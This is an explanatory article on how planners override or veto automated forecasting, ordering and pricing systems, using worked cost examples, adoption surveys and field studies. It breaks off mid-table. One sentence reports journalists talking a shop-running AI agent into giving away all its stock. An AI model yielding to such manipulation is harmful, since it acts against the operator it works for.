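# Human Vetoes over Automated Inventory, Pricing and Planning Decisions

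## From forecast to order or price, and where a person can intervene

Retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers use software to forecast how many units of each product customers will buy. Other software uses the forecast to calculate how many units to order or make and what price to charge. This software used to recommend quantities and prices, and a planner made the decision. Increasingly, the software makes the decision and carries it out, and the planner can object.

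An override is any human change to, or rejection of, a system's forecast, order or price. A veto is an override that stops a decision the system would otherwise carry out. A large retailer's system makes such decisions for thousands of stock-keeping units (SKUs), the distinct products it tracks, so a planner with the right to veto any decision may still stop very few of the bad ones.

### How a forecast becomes an order

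Suppose the shop orders a product once for the coming season and has none in stock. The forecast is 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, so demand should fall between 80 and 120 about two times in three. The shop loses 6 dollars of profit for each unit it is short and 2 dollars for each unit left over.

Ordering exactly 100 would be too cautious, since running short hurts three times as much as having too many. To see how much more to order, think about adding one more unit. If demand turns out to be no larger than the order already is, the extra unit sits unsold and costs 2 dollars. Otherwise it sells and earns 6. Call the chance of the first outcome F. Adding a unit pays as long as 6 × (1 − F) is bigger than 2 × F, and the two sides become equal at

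F = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

Inventory textbooks call this number the critical ratio. The order should be large enough to cover demand three times in four. If demand follows a bell curve, that point lies 0.674 standard deviations above the forecast:

order = 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113.5 units.

Even this order costs something, because demand is uncertain. On average the shop loses about 51 dollars to shortages and leftovers together.

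If a data error, such as loading a sales file three times, raises the forecast to 300, the same formula gives an order of about 313.5. It does not check whether 300 is plausible. Customers still want about 100, so some 213 units stay on the shelf and the cost is roughly 427 dollars instead of 51. Some systems also increase the standard deviation in proportion to the forecast and would order about 340.

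*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares methods that include this two-step routine, a demand estimate followed by an ordering rule. Another method has a large language model make all the ordering decisions directly. A planner checking the two-step routine for mistakes can trace an odd-looking 313.5 back to the 300, but when a language model writes the order directly, there may be no separate forecast to check.

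Pricing works in much the same way. The software estimates how many units will sell at each price and picks the most profitable one. If it wrongly forecasts demand for 300 units when the shop holds 113, the stock looks scarce, so the software raises the price and drives away customers who would have paid the normal one. In production planning, the forecast sets the materials, machine hours and shifts. These decisions differ in how long a mistake stays reversible. A buyer can often cancel a purchase order before the supplier ships it, but a price applies to the next customer, and a factory cannot restore cloth it has already cut.

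The forecast also feeds into later decisions. Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) describes a consumer goods manufacturer whose software consists of several AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction. One agent detected orders in the East region running more than 5% above plan, and a second raised the region's forecast. A third used that forecast to project a stockout within 14 days, and a fourth calculated that the best remedy was to move 1,000 units from a central warehouse. The surge was real. If it had come from a duplicated sales file, the same steps would have produced a tidy analysis recommending that 1,000 units be trucked to a warehouse that did not need them.

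### Four modes, and one bad forecast in each

Companies give people a place in this process in roughly four ways.

The lightest form of automation is advice. The planner sees a forecast of 300 and a suggested order of 313.5, but the shop orders nothing unless she writes the order herself. If she knows the product sells about 100, she can ignore the suggestion or move only part of the way towards it, which researchers call discounting.

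When a person must approve each decision, the system drafts the complete order and holds it until they agree. The food supplier GrubMarket introduced an agent of this kind in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders*, the agent prepares distributors' purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before creating the order. But a bad order arrives already drafted, perhaps as one line among hundreds, and accepting it takes less effort than questioning it. Advice and approval are both forms of advisory mode, in which the system recommends and waits.

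Under review of exceptions, the system places most orders itself and holds back only those that an exception rule picks out. *Flowr* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes purchase orders for supermarket chains. The agent must flag a product for human review if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier scores above 0.80 for reliability, or if demand spikes more than 40% above its four-week average. If that average is 100, a forecast of 135 would not meet the last condition, but a forecast of 300 would, unless the same data error had also inflated the average. In *Flowr* a supervisor still approves the consolidated orders, so the rule only adds a warning. If a company kept the rule but dropped the supervisor's approval, it would be reviewing only exceptions, and the order based on 135 would go out without anyone checking it.

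In full automation with monitoring, the order for 313.5 goes to the supplier at once. People watch totals such as spending, stock value and the share of demand met, and they notice a problem when one of these drifts or a delivery arrives at three times its usual size. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a company that went about this far in 2026, when it gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a Stockholm café. These last two arrangements are forms of automatic mode because, except for orders that a rule holds back, the system's decision takes effect unless a person steps in.

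Trade labels are a poor guide to which mode a company uses. Supply Chain Management Review calls its agent design "human-on-the-loop", which suggests a supervisor watching a machine act, but planners in that design approve every action. It is safer to ask what happens to an order when nobody responds.

### What exactly a person can change

A planner who spots the 300 has up to four ways of dealing with it, and they are not equally good.

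She can correct the input by deleting the duplicated sales. The forecast then returns to 100 and the order to 113.5, and every price, transfer and staffing plan that uses the forecast is corrected the next time it is calculated. She can instead change the output by typing 113.5 over 313.5. That fixes the order but leaves the forecast at 300, which will affect other plans and probably the next order.

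Blocking the action is cruder, because the shop then has nothing to sell unless somebody writes a new order. On the figures above, the shop would lose about 600 dollars of profit (100 units at 6 dollars each), whereas letting the wrong order through costs 427 dollars. So a planner who can block the order but has no time to correct it does more damage by stopping this error than by missing it. With other costs, blocking could easily be the better choice, for instance if the unsold stock were fresh fish that would spoil.

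Last, a person can switch the whole system off. This stops the good orders as well as the bad one, and it helps only if staff can still place orders by hand.

### When a veto is meaningful

For a veto to work, three things have to happen in sequence. The error has to reach a person, the person has to recognise it as an error, and the person has to stop it in time. The chance that all three happen is

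chance of stopping an error = reach × recognition × stopping,

where each factor assumes that the previous step succeeded. Suppose half of all bad orders reach a reviewer, the reviewer recognises 60% of those, and 80% of the recognised ones are still stoppable. The veto then catches 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of bad orders. Giving reviewers a perfect stop button raises the figure only to 30%. And if no bad order ever reaches anyone, the chance is zero, whatever authority the job description grants.

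The factor that most limits a veto depends on the mode. Under advice and approval, every order waits for a person, so a veto depends almost entirely on whether that person recognizes a bad order. Under review of exceptions, the rule for flagging exceptions determines which orders reach a person. Under full automation, few orders reach a person, and there is little time to stop them. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) write that detecting a problem, deciding and acting once took days and can now take minutes. Metzger works for the software company SAP, and they present this speed as an advantage, but they add that a poorly governed system can also make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale.

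A veto has a price too, because reviewers also block good decisions. Per order, its net benefit is roughly

p × v × L − (1 − p) × f × C,

where p is the share of orders that are wrong, v the chance of stopping a wrong one, L the loss avoided by correcting it, f the share of good orders that reviewers block, and C the cost of each such block. Say one order in a hundred is wrong in the way described. Correcting it saves about 376 dollars (427 less the 51 that even the right order costs), and with v at 24% the veto earns about 90 cents per order. Blocking a good order outright costs about 549 dollars. The veto therefore loses money once reviewers block more than about one good order in 600, and that is before anyone has paid the reviewers. This is the harsh case, since in practice many blocked orders merely arrive late.

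Waiting for a person to approve a decision can be expensive. HFS Research's *The supply chain AI debate is over* gives the example of a shipment that needs to be rerouted by air. The firm argues that if a wrong automated choice adds 50 dollars per kilo, waiting seven hours for somebody to log in and approve the route costs more than the mistake would. It would keep human approval for medical supplies, where a shortage can harm patients.

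### How far companies had moved by late 2026

The surveys mostly ask companies whether they use AI or where it has brought benefits, and seldom what share of their orders are placed without human review. A company that uses machine learning to forecast can still have a planner approve every order, while one that reports no AI use can have an old fixed rule that reorders stock automatically every night. The figures are therefore indirect evidence, but most of them support the same conclusion.

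The broadest figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau's business survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses, a response rate of around 10%. It found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Among the firms that used AI, 52% had it in sales and marketing, while distribution, production and sourcing were the functions least likely to have it. In spring 2026, around 14% of retail businesses used AI, against 19.8% of all businesses, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

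Large companies are further along, but their systems are mostly advisory. In October and November 2025, the advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least 250 million dollars. It found that only 17% were redesigning their processes around AI straight away, while the other 83% were adding it use by use or scaling it gradually. In *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, Garro, Caffrey and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy BCG asked more than 180 planning leaders which technologies had delivered the most value. Dashboards came first with 74%, while about one in five named planning automation and 7% named generative AI or agents.

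In its survey with the services firm Genpact, HFS Research screened 242 senior supply chain leaders. Of these, 83% worked at organisations that were investing in AI, but only 13% at ones that had finished deploying it in even one area of the supply chain. HFS Research then held roundtables with more than 30 executives in New York and London, and hardly any could point to an activity that their software handles from start to finish without human involvement. The exceptions were small, such as matching invoices to orders or choosing a carrier. One reason the executives gave is that managers still insist on approving routine decisions one by one, so companies install agents but use them only to make recommendations. Gartner's McDaniel (2026) formed a similar impression from dozens of conversations at two conferences, writing in *The Messy Reality of Supply Chain Automation* that most companies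 have no autonomous process behind their demand plan.

Some reports give higher figures. GEP's *How Far Will AI Agents Go?* cites an Economist Impact survey, conducted for the procurement software company, which found that 40% of firms already use AI agents in cross-functional roles. But the tasks GEP lists include supplier onboarding, contract negotiation and compliance, and an agent can help with all of those without committing the company to a purchase. BCG's *How AI Agents Are Transforming Supply Chains* reports that 44% of companies are deploying AI in supply chain management, but that most have not moved beyond narrow uses and assistant-style tools.

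The planning software vendor RELEX surveyed 514 retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chain leaders in January 2026, and 54% preferred AI to recommend and humans to decide. The Shelby Report (2026), a grocery trade publication, reports that another 10% "would trust" AI with fully independent decisions. RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) describes the same 10% in one place as already trusting AI with critical decisions and in another as comfortable letting it make some decisions alone. These descriptions mix attitudes with use, so the much-repeated 10% figure does not show how many leaders already let AI decide alone.

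Vendors describe more advanced systems. Blue Yonder, which sells supply chain software, presents its products as agents that act while people supervise. Wilson (2026), in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work*, reports an interview in which the company's design chief said it removes steps that the system no longer needs a person to confirm. Someone could have seen the 300 at each of those steps. Amazon now offers its marketplace sellers a tool with similar aims (Wheatley, 2026, *Amazon's new plugin lets sellers manage their entire e-commerce business with AI*), and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) describes retail agents as moving from recommending products to managing inventory and completing purchases. These products show that the technology is on sale, but not how many buyers let it run alone, and early trials give some reason for caution. PYMNTS's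 *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom persuaded an agent running a shop to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Many of the most striking numbers are predictions, many of them from Gartner. Gartner expects 60% of supply chain planners' roles to have shifted from execution to oversight by 2029, a forecast repeated in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Human Plus AI*. In the version Deloitte quotes, Gartner predicts that half of cross-functional supply chain software will use agents to execute decisions autonomously by 2030. Gartner also predicts that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. Executives seem to agree on the direction, since 8 in 10 of the 469 that Gartner surveyed in 2025 expected autonomous business to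 be the dominant form by 2030. These figures don't measure what companies do now. McDaniel remarks that predictions, like forecasts, are usually wrong, and Gartner's announcement of the 2031 prediction includes advice to restrict full automation to low-risk decisions for now.

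## How people treat surprising forecasts when the system only advises

Most companies still let software recommend and people decide, so a planner who sees a forecast of 300 units for a product that normally sells 100 has the final say. How well this protects the company depends on how often planners change the forecasts and whether they change the right ones. Researchers were measuring both long before companies called this software AI.

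### How often people override

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that people change or reject. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, software produced a statistical forecast that staff could alter. They report that staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average, a figure that is often quoted.

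*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies, reports how many forecasts staff changed at each one. They changed 92% of 2,360 monthly forecasts at the food manufacturer, 63% of 5,165 at the drug company and 61% of 2,803 at the maker of cleaning products. The retailer supplied weekly forecasts for two groups of products, and its staff changed 14% of 12,400 in one group and 8% of 43,340 in the other. Across all four companies, staff changed 19% of 66,068 forecasts, so the 75% figure cannot apply to all 60,000. The rate comes close to 75% only if one averages the rates of the three manufacturers (72%) and leaves out the retailer.

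Workload probably explains part of the gap. The retailer's four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. They changed only 8% of them, but that was still about 500 each per week, or roughly one every five minutes. The drug company, by contrast, held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in these meetings change more of the early forecasts and accept the later ones as they tire. This is only an anecdote, but if it holds generally, whether anyone queries the 300 may depend on where it comes on the agenda.

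The retailer's low override rate doesn't mean its software was good. Using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have been more accurate than either the software's forecast or the staff's corrected version. A high override rate can reflect meddling or a sensible response to a poor system, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations across five supermarkets and found that store managers consistently changed the system's suggested orders, in particular by placing them earlier. Managers may do this because they think the system performs badly, or because their own incentives differ from its goal of minimising cost.

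In a later supermarket study, *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, staff overrode 21% of proposed orders. The study covers packaged meat and ready meals at an upmarket European chain, where one person per product group in each store confirms or changes every proposed order. Of 11,343 proposals, staff accepted 8,925, cut 1,780 and raised 638.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) uses 374,366 pricing observations from seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended a price each week and a manager for each country made the decision. In the winter 2010 sale, managers changed 39% of recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and about 54% in countries where franchises ran them. They usually chose a lower price than the software recommended. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while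 the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

The managers seem to have been following their old rule of thumb of marking a product down if it would not sell out before the sale ended. The software was maximising revenue, which sometimes means ending the season with unsold stock. Each additional week needed to sell the stock was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of an override. Having more prices to set was also associated with more overrides in countries where Zara owned the stores, but slightly fewer in the franchises, so a heavy workload does not always make people more likely to accept the software's prices. Zara later added the expected revenue to the screen, which alone had no significant effect. When the company also gave managers a reference point for judging it, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points from its 46.4% baseline.

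Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite an even higher rate at a consumer electronics company, whose experts were overriding more than 80% of their inventory system's recommendations a year after it was introduced. They also point out a weakness in all such figures. A manager whose price matches the recommendation may have followed the software, or she may have already had that price in mind. An accepted forecast is not evidence that anyone relied on it or checked it.

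### Which changes make a forecast better

Forecast value added is the gain or loss in accuracy caused by a step such as human adjustment. For a single forecast it can be written as

forecast value added = error of the system's forecast − error of the changed forecast,

with both errors counted as positive numbers. Suppose the planner lowers the 300 to 160. If customers then buy 100 units, the error falls from 200 to 60 and she has added 140 units of accuracy. If they buy 300, the error rises from zero to 140 and she has destroyed as much as she would otherwise have gained.

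Fildes and Goodwin report that the staff's changes reduced average error across the three manufacturers by 3.6 percentage points, a modest gain given the number of meetings involved. According to the 2006 working paper, the mean error fell from 46.9% of actual sales to 26.6% when staff lowered a forecast, but rose from 29.1% to 39.6% when they raised one. The median error for raised forecasts fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, which suggests that a minority of very large misses caused most of the increase in the mean.

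More than a third of the manufacturers' raises were in the wrong direction, with sales coming in below the original forecast. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. Small raises were in the right direction only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, whereas large reductions were in the right direction 79% of the time. They think forecasters make big changes only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many of the small changes seemed intended more to show that the forecasters were still doing their job.

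By these standards, cutting the forecast from 300 to 160 is a promising override because it is large and downward. If the data error had gone the other way, say because a sales file had failed to load and the forecast had dropped to 30, the planner would have to raise the forecast, and raises have a worse record. However, that record comes mostly from planners who expected a promotion to do well rather than from planners who had found a missing file.

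The retailer's upward adjustments to forecasts roughly doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Part of the reason is that its forecasters were often estimating a level of demand that customers would rarely exceed, because that told them how much stock to hold. In the running example, this is like entering 113.5 as the forecast when the best estimate of demand is 100. If the ordering formula then adds its own margin of 13.5, the shop orders 127, which includes the safety margin twice.

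Clear instructions may not stop forecasters from letting product availability targets influence their demand forecasts. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which this happened even after forecasters were told to predict only the most likely demand. Their own experiment had 313 participants, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. A high availability target raised forecasts more during sales promotions, but its effect did not clearly depend on whether the product was perishable.

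Four companies are a small sample, so the most useful check is a later pooled analysis. In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2024; journal issue 2025), Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the SKUs. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically helped, particularly when they were large. Results varied so much between companies that the overall average is a poor guide to any one company's planners. Fahimnia and colleagues quote the rate of improvement in accuracy as running from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another.

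People usually defend overrides by arguing that planners have information the software lacks, such as news of a competitor's strike or a promotion next month. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only slightly informative. But the evidence would also be weak if nobody had written down the reasons for overrides. None of the four companies in the older study recorded reasons effectively, although 69% of companies in an accompanying survey claimed to do so.

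Better software has not changed the pattern much. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, analysed 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer in 2019, one for each product, store and day. Planners' large upward changes were common and often inaccurate, while their large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate. Overall, the planners did not improve accuracy.

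Managers seemed to contribute useful knowledge in a field experiment at a convenience store chain in mainland China. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) compared shops that received recommended orders with shops that carried on as before. According to Chong's *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, an account from Xu's university, the system ran in about 20 shops for more than six months in 2019, and managers' daily ordering time fell from 72 minutes to around 45. Service levels, which measure how reliably goods are in stock, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory. Neither account gives an override rate, but managers often ordered popular items early or in larger quantities, such as extra drinks in a heatwave, because they expected a rise in demand that the system had not yet detected. They were more likely to postpone orders for slow sellers.

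The recommendations came from a basic moving average, which does not account for heatwaves, so managers had plenty of information to add. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, an abstract that appears to describe an earlier analysis of the same project, is less favorable to the managers. It reports that they complied least when the algorithm was most precise and more readily when it was least precise, a pattern it calls a "compliance trap". Steady demand is easy for the algorithm to forecast, but it also makes a manager feel that she can do without the algorithm. If a product reliably sells 100 units, this confidence would help her reject a false forecast of 300, but it would make her decisions somewhat worse in ordinary weeks, when the forecast is accurate.

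Downward changes also look less reassuring when they are made to orders. After a product has sold out, the sales figures understate what customers wanted. If a shop had 60 ready meals and sold all of them by noon, its records show sales of 60 although customers might have bought 100. A system that allows for the missing sales proposes a larger order, which looks excessive to the person confirming it. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that staff cut 21% of proposals when the product had sold out in the previous week, compared with 15% otherwise, and that cuts after a sell-out were more likely to lead to another sell-out. An even stronger predictor of a cut was that the proposal looked large compared with the shop's recent orders. Cutting such proposals would catch a mistaken order for 313.5, but it would also reduce orders meant to meet a real surge in demand.

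One remedy is to correct the planners' adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets applied a debiasing procedure to the adjusted forecasts, and it improved them. Such procedures use past records to estimate how far people's changes tend to miss, and in which direction. If a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, and she raises a forecast from 100 to 160, a simple correction would lower it to 130. The drawback is that she no longer makes the final decision. When she really does know about a large order, the correction will halve that increase too, unless she can exempt it.

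### Moving part of the way

A planner who discounts the 300 settles on a number between it and her own:

final estimate = own estimate + w × (system's estimate − own estimate).

The weight w is 0 if she ignores the system and 1 if she accepts its figure, so discounting means using a weight below 1. If her own estimate is 100 and the system's is 300, a weight of 0.3 gives 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 160. The ordering formula adds its usual 13.5, so she orders about 173.5 units.

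We can treat demand as exactly 100 units if the spike is false and exactly 300 if it is real. As before, each unsold unit costs 2 dollars and each unit short costs 6. If the spike is false, the discounted order leaves 73.5 units unsold, which costs the shop 147 dollars. If it is real, the shop runs 126.5 units short, which costs 759 dollars.

| What the planner does | Order | Cost if the spike is false | Cost if the spike is real |
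|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 113.5 | $27 | $1,119 |
| Discounts it (w = 0.3) | 173.5 | $147 | $759 |
| Follows it | 313.5 | $427 | $27 |

Compared with following the system, discounting saves 280 dollars when the spike is false and loses 732 when it is real. If p is the chance that the spike is real, the two choices cost the same on average when

280 × (1 − p) = 732 × p, so p = 280 / 1,012, or about 28%.

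Discounting is therefore worthwhile only if the planner thinks the chance that demand has really tripled is below about 28%. The choice of weight hardly changes this break-even point, which is about 29% when w is 0.5.

Below 28%, though, ignoring the spike completely is also an option, and it costs less than discounting whenever the chance of a real spike is under 25% (one minus the critical ratio of 0.75). Discounting is therefore the best of the three choices only when that chance is between 25% and 28%. The compromise feels prudent even though demand of 160 was not one of the possible outcomes.

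Splitting the difference between the planner's figure and the software's works much better when the truth could lie anywhere between them. If both are reasonable but imprecise estimates of the same demand, combining them cancels out some of the errors. But a sales file either was or wasn't loaded three times, and the planner can check. If she puts the chance of a real spike at one in four, she expects to lose 300 dollars whether she ignores the forecast or discounts it. If she opened the sales file first, she would lose 27 dollars whichever answer she found.

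The example also shows that an override can improve accuracy and still lose money. Cutting the forecast from 300 to 160 reduces the error by 140 units if the spike is false and increases it by 140 if the spike is real, so on average it improves accuracy whenever the chance of a real spike is below 50%. It raises profit on average only when that chance is below 28%. Between 28% and 50%, a planner who discounts the spike will on average improve her forecast but lose the shop money, because running short costs three times as much as having too many. Forecast value added therefore cannot establish on its own whether overrides raise profit.

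### Do people distrust algorithms or defer to them?

Two well-known lines of psychological research on how much weight people give an algorithm's advice seem to contradict each other. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, and often preferred a human forecaster even after seeing the algorithm do better. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation. People moved further towards advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite both as evidence that context matters.

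Much of the conflict between Dietvorst's and Logg's findings comes from how the studies were set up. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's mostly received advice without any record of past errors. The studies also made different comparisons. Someone who gives a weight of 0.4 to an algorithm's advice and 0.3 to a stranger's appreciates algorithms in Logg's sense, but still trusts her own estimate more than either. Experience also matters. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites Logg and colleagues for the finding that practitioners were more reluctant than students to follow algorithms.

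The kind of task may also matter. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues credit Harvey and De Baets (2024) with reconciling the earlier findings by comparing forecasts people make from cues, such as a student's grades, with forecasts they make by extending a series of past values, which is closer to what a demand planner does.

A planner has usually seen the software fail, considers herself an expert and compares its forecasts with her own. These conditions are closer to those that produce aversion than to those that produce appreciation, so one would expect her to discount its forecasts. Evidence from companies published in 2026 largely fits this expectation. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations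 from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Planners made larger changes when forecasts were poor and smaller ones as the system improved. They reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from AI, apparently because they had expected more of it.

McKinley and colleagues report that the AI label had no significant effect of its own in the laboratory, although planners at the retailer did make larger changes to the AI forecasts. The laboratory result is the cleaner test of the label because, at the retailer, the new name arrived together with an unfamiliar system, and either could have made planners more inclined to intervene.

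In an experiment reported in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people saw identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. A good record may therefore increase trust in an AI system less than it would increase trust in a colleague, while McKinley's results suggest that a bad record reduces trust in the system more. If both findings hold in planning departments, a company that introduces a better system should expect planners to keep discounting its forecasts for some time after it has proved more accurate.

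In two studies, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*) found that people's preference for human or algorithmic advisers did not predict whether or how they used the advice. A company therefore learns little about its future override rate by surveying its planners about their trust in AI.

Giving people some control seems to make them more willing to use a system. In later work, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi describes a field experiment at a vending machine business. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but became more willing once it incorporated their own forecasts.

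Allowing people to make only small changes seems to suit ordinary forecasts, because such changes do little harm to accuracy and may make people accept the rest. But it is a bad way to catch gross errors. If the shop let its planner change any forecast by at most 5%, she could lower the forecast of 300 only to 285, and the order would still be about 298.5 units.

In advisory mode, even a reluctant or muddled planner gives the shop some protection, because no order goes out until she enters a number. She might not know that a sales file was loaded three times and simply feel that 300 looks high, but that vague doubt would still reduce the cost of the error from 427 dollars to 147. If the software instead sends the order to the supplier automatically overnight, her doubt has no effect. The order is for 313.5 units, and the weight on the system's estimate is 1.

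## When overrides raise profit and when they lower it

Most studies of overrides measure whether they make forecasts more accurate. Two field experiments in car-parts retailing measured profit instead, and their main results were opposite. Both involved merchants, the buyers who decide which parts a chain of shops should carry. In the first experiment, following the merchants' overrides cut profit by 5.77%. In the second, letting merchants change the software's forecasts raised profit by 4.92%.

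### Buyers who refused to drop slow parts

Car parts are hard to stock. A single car model contains about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account of the first experiment from one researcher's university, George Mason. A driver whose car has broken down won't wait for a back order, so a shop without the part loses the sale. Yet demand for each part is so low that retailers turn over their stock only about once a year.

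The retailer in the experiment had built a tool to find parts that didn't justify their shelf space. It forecast demand for each part in each shop, using data such as local car registrations, weather and sales histories, and flagged the weakest parts for removal. Buyers could reject a flag and keep the part, and they rejected more than half of the flags.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether the buyers' overrides raised profit. For 12 months, the retailer honoured the overrides in some randomly chosen shops and removed every product the software flagged in the others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. The shops that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than the others.

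The buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage parts (those new to the market), but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority.

The likely reason is how people get their cars repaired. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealership, which buys parts from the original manufacturer, such as Bosch. An independent retailer sells few parts for that model until the warranties run out. Suppose dealers have ordered thousands of alternators for a three-year-old model and the retailer has sold two. The alternator looks like a poor seller in the retailer's records, so the software may flag it. But the supplier can see that it often fails and that owners will soon be shopping outside the dealerships. The retailer's buyer can learn this by asking, and Kesavan and Kushwaha's interviews showed that buyers and suppliers often discuss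 such things.

The same conversation adds much less for an alternator that the retailer has sold for ten years, because the historical data for an old part usually reflect current conditions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* makes the general point that ordering rules rely on historical data and work badly when those data don't reflect current conditions.

If the retailer had accepted overrides only for growth-stage parts, a rough estimate is that they would have raised its profit by about 0.7% instead of lowering it by 5.77%. This assumes that growth-stage parts brought in 3% of profit, which is a guess based on their share of products in the second experiment. A 23% improvement on that 3% adds about 0.7% to total profit, so the overrides on all other parts must have lowered it by about 6.5%.

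It is less clear why the buyers rejected so many flags on older parts. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* cites the experiment as an example of distrust of algorithms leading to worse performance. That may be right, but the experiment measured the rejections' effect on profit, which would be the same whether buyers distrusted the software or overrated their own supplier gossip.

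The 5.77% cost of overrides comes from a year when, as far as the published accounts show, nothing went badly wrong with the software. A 12-month trial probably won't include an error as serious as a sales file loaded three times. At that rate, a retailer earning 100 million dollars a year would lose about 58 million dollars over a decade by honouring every override, which would still make sense if it prevented one 60-million-dollar disaster in that time. But it would be a poorly targeted safeguard, because the buyers used most of their vetoes on ordinary slow sellers.

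### Merchants who changed the forecast

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a different kind of control, in which merchants at a US car parts chain could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to make the stocking decision. Letting merchants change the forecast raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with automation without human changes.

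According to the *Web Appendix* by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, the experiment covered 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers and involved 24 merchants. On average, the chain added each SKU to about 5 shops and removed it from about 21. This time the researchers compared two groups of products instead of two groups of shops, and the groups had similar margins, stock levels and supplier sizes beforehand. The gain stayed positive in all seven of their robustness checks, including one that left out SKUs with no sales and one that left out the most extreme 2% of results.

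These merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin SKUs and 79% of low-margin ones among established products, and for 73% and 72% among products from large suppliers. The changes averaged between 12% and 17% of the forecast. So the merchants who raised profit probably overrode more often than the buyers who lowered it, which is another reason not to judge overrides by their frequency.

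Kesavan and colleagues explain the gains with a psychological framework based on motivation, opportunity and ability. A merchant has more motivation to think hard about a part that earns a lot of money. She has more opportunity to improve on the algorithm when the part is new and has a short sales history. She has more ability when the supplier is large, presumably because a large supplier sees more of the market.

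Of the three factors, product age made the biggest difference to a given SKU. When Kesavan and colleagues put all three into one regression, being a growth product increased the benefit of human changes about ten times as much as having a large supplier, and a high margin had an even smaller effect. The merchants also reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts (the average of the squared forecast errors, scaled for the number of shops) from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth products, but hardly changed it for established ones. This is the finding on which the two experiments best support each other.

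But only 521 of the SKUs, about 3%, were growth products. Ranking all the SKUs by the gross margin they earned in the previous year and dividing the list into tenths shows where the money came from. The last column of the table gives the effect of the merchants' changes on profit, measured in standard deviations of profit, with a plus sign where the changes helped.

| SKUs ranked by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Effect of merchants' changes on profit |
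|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | +0.495 |
| Second | 21.0% | +0.233 |
| Third | 8.5% | +0.071 |
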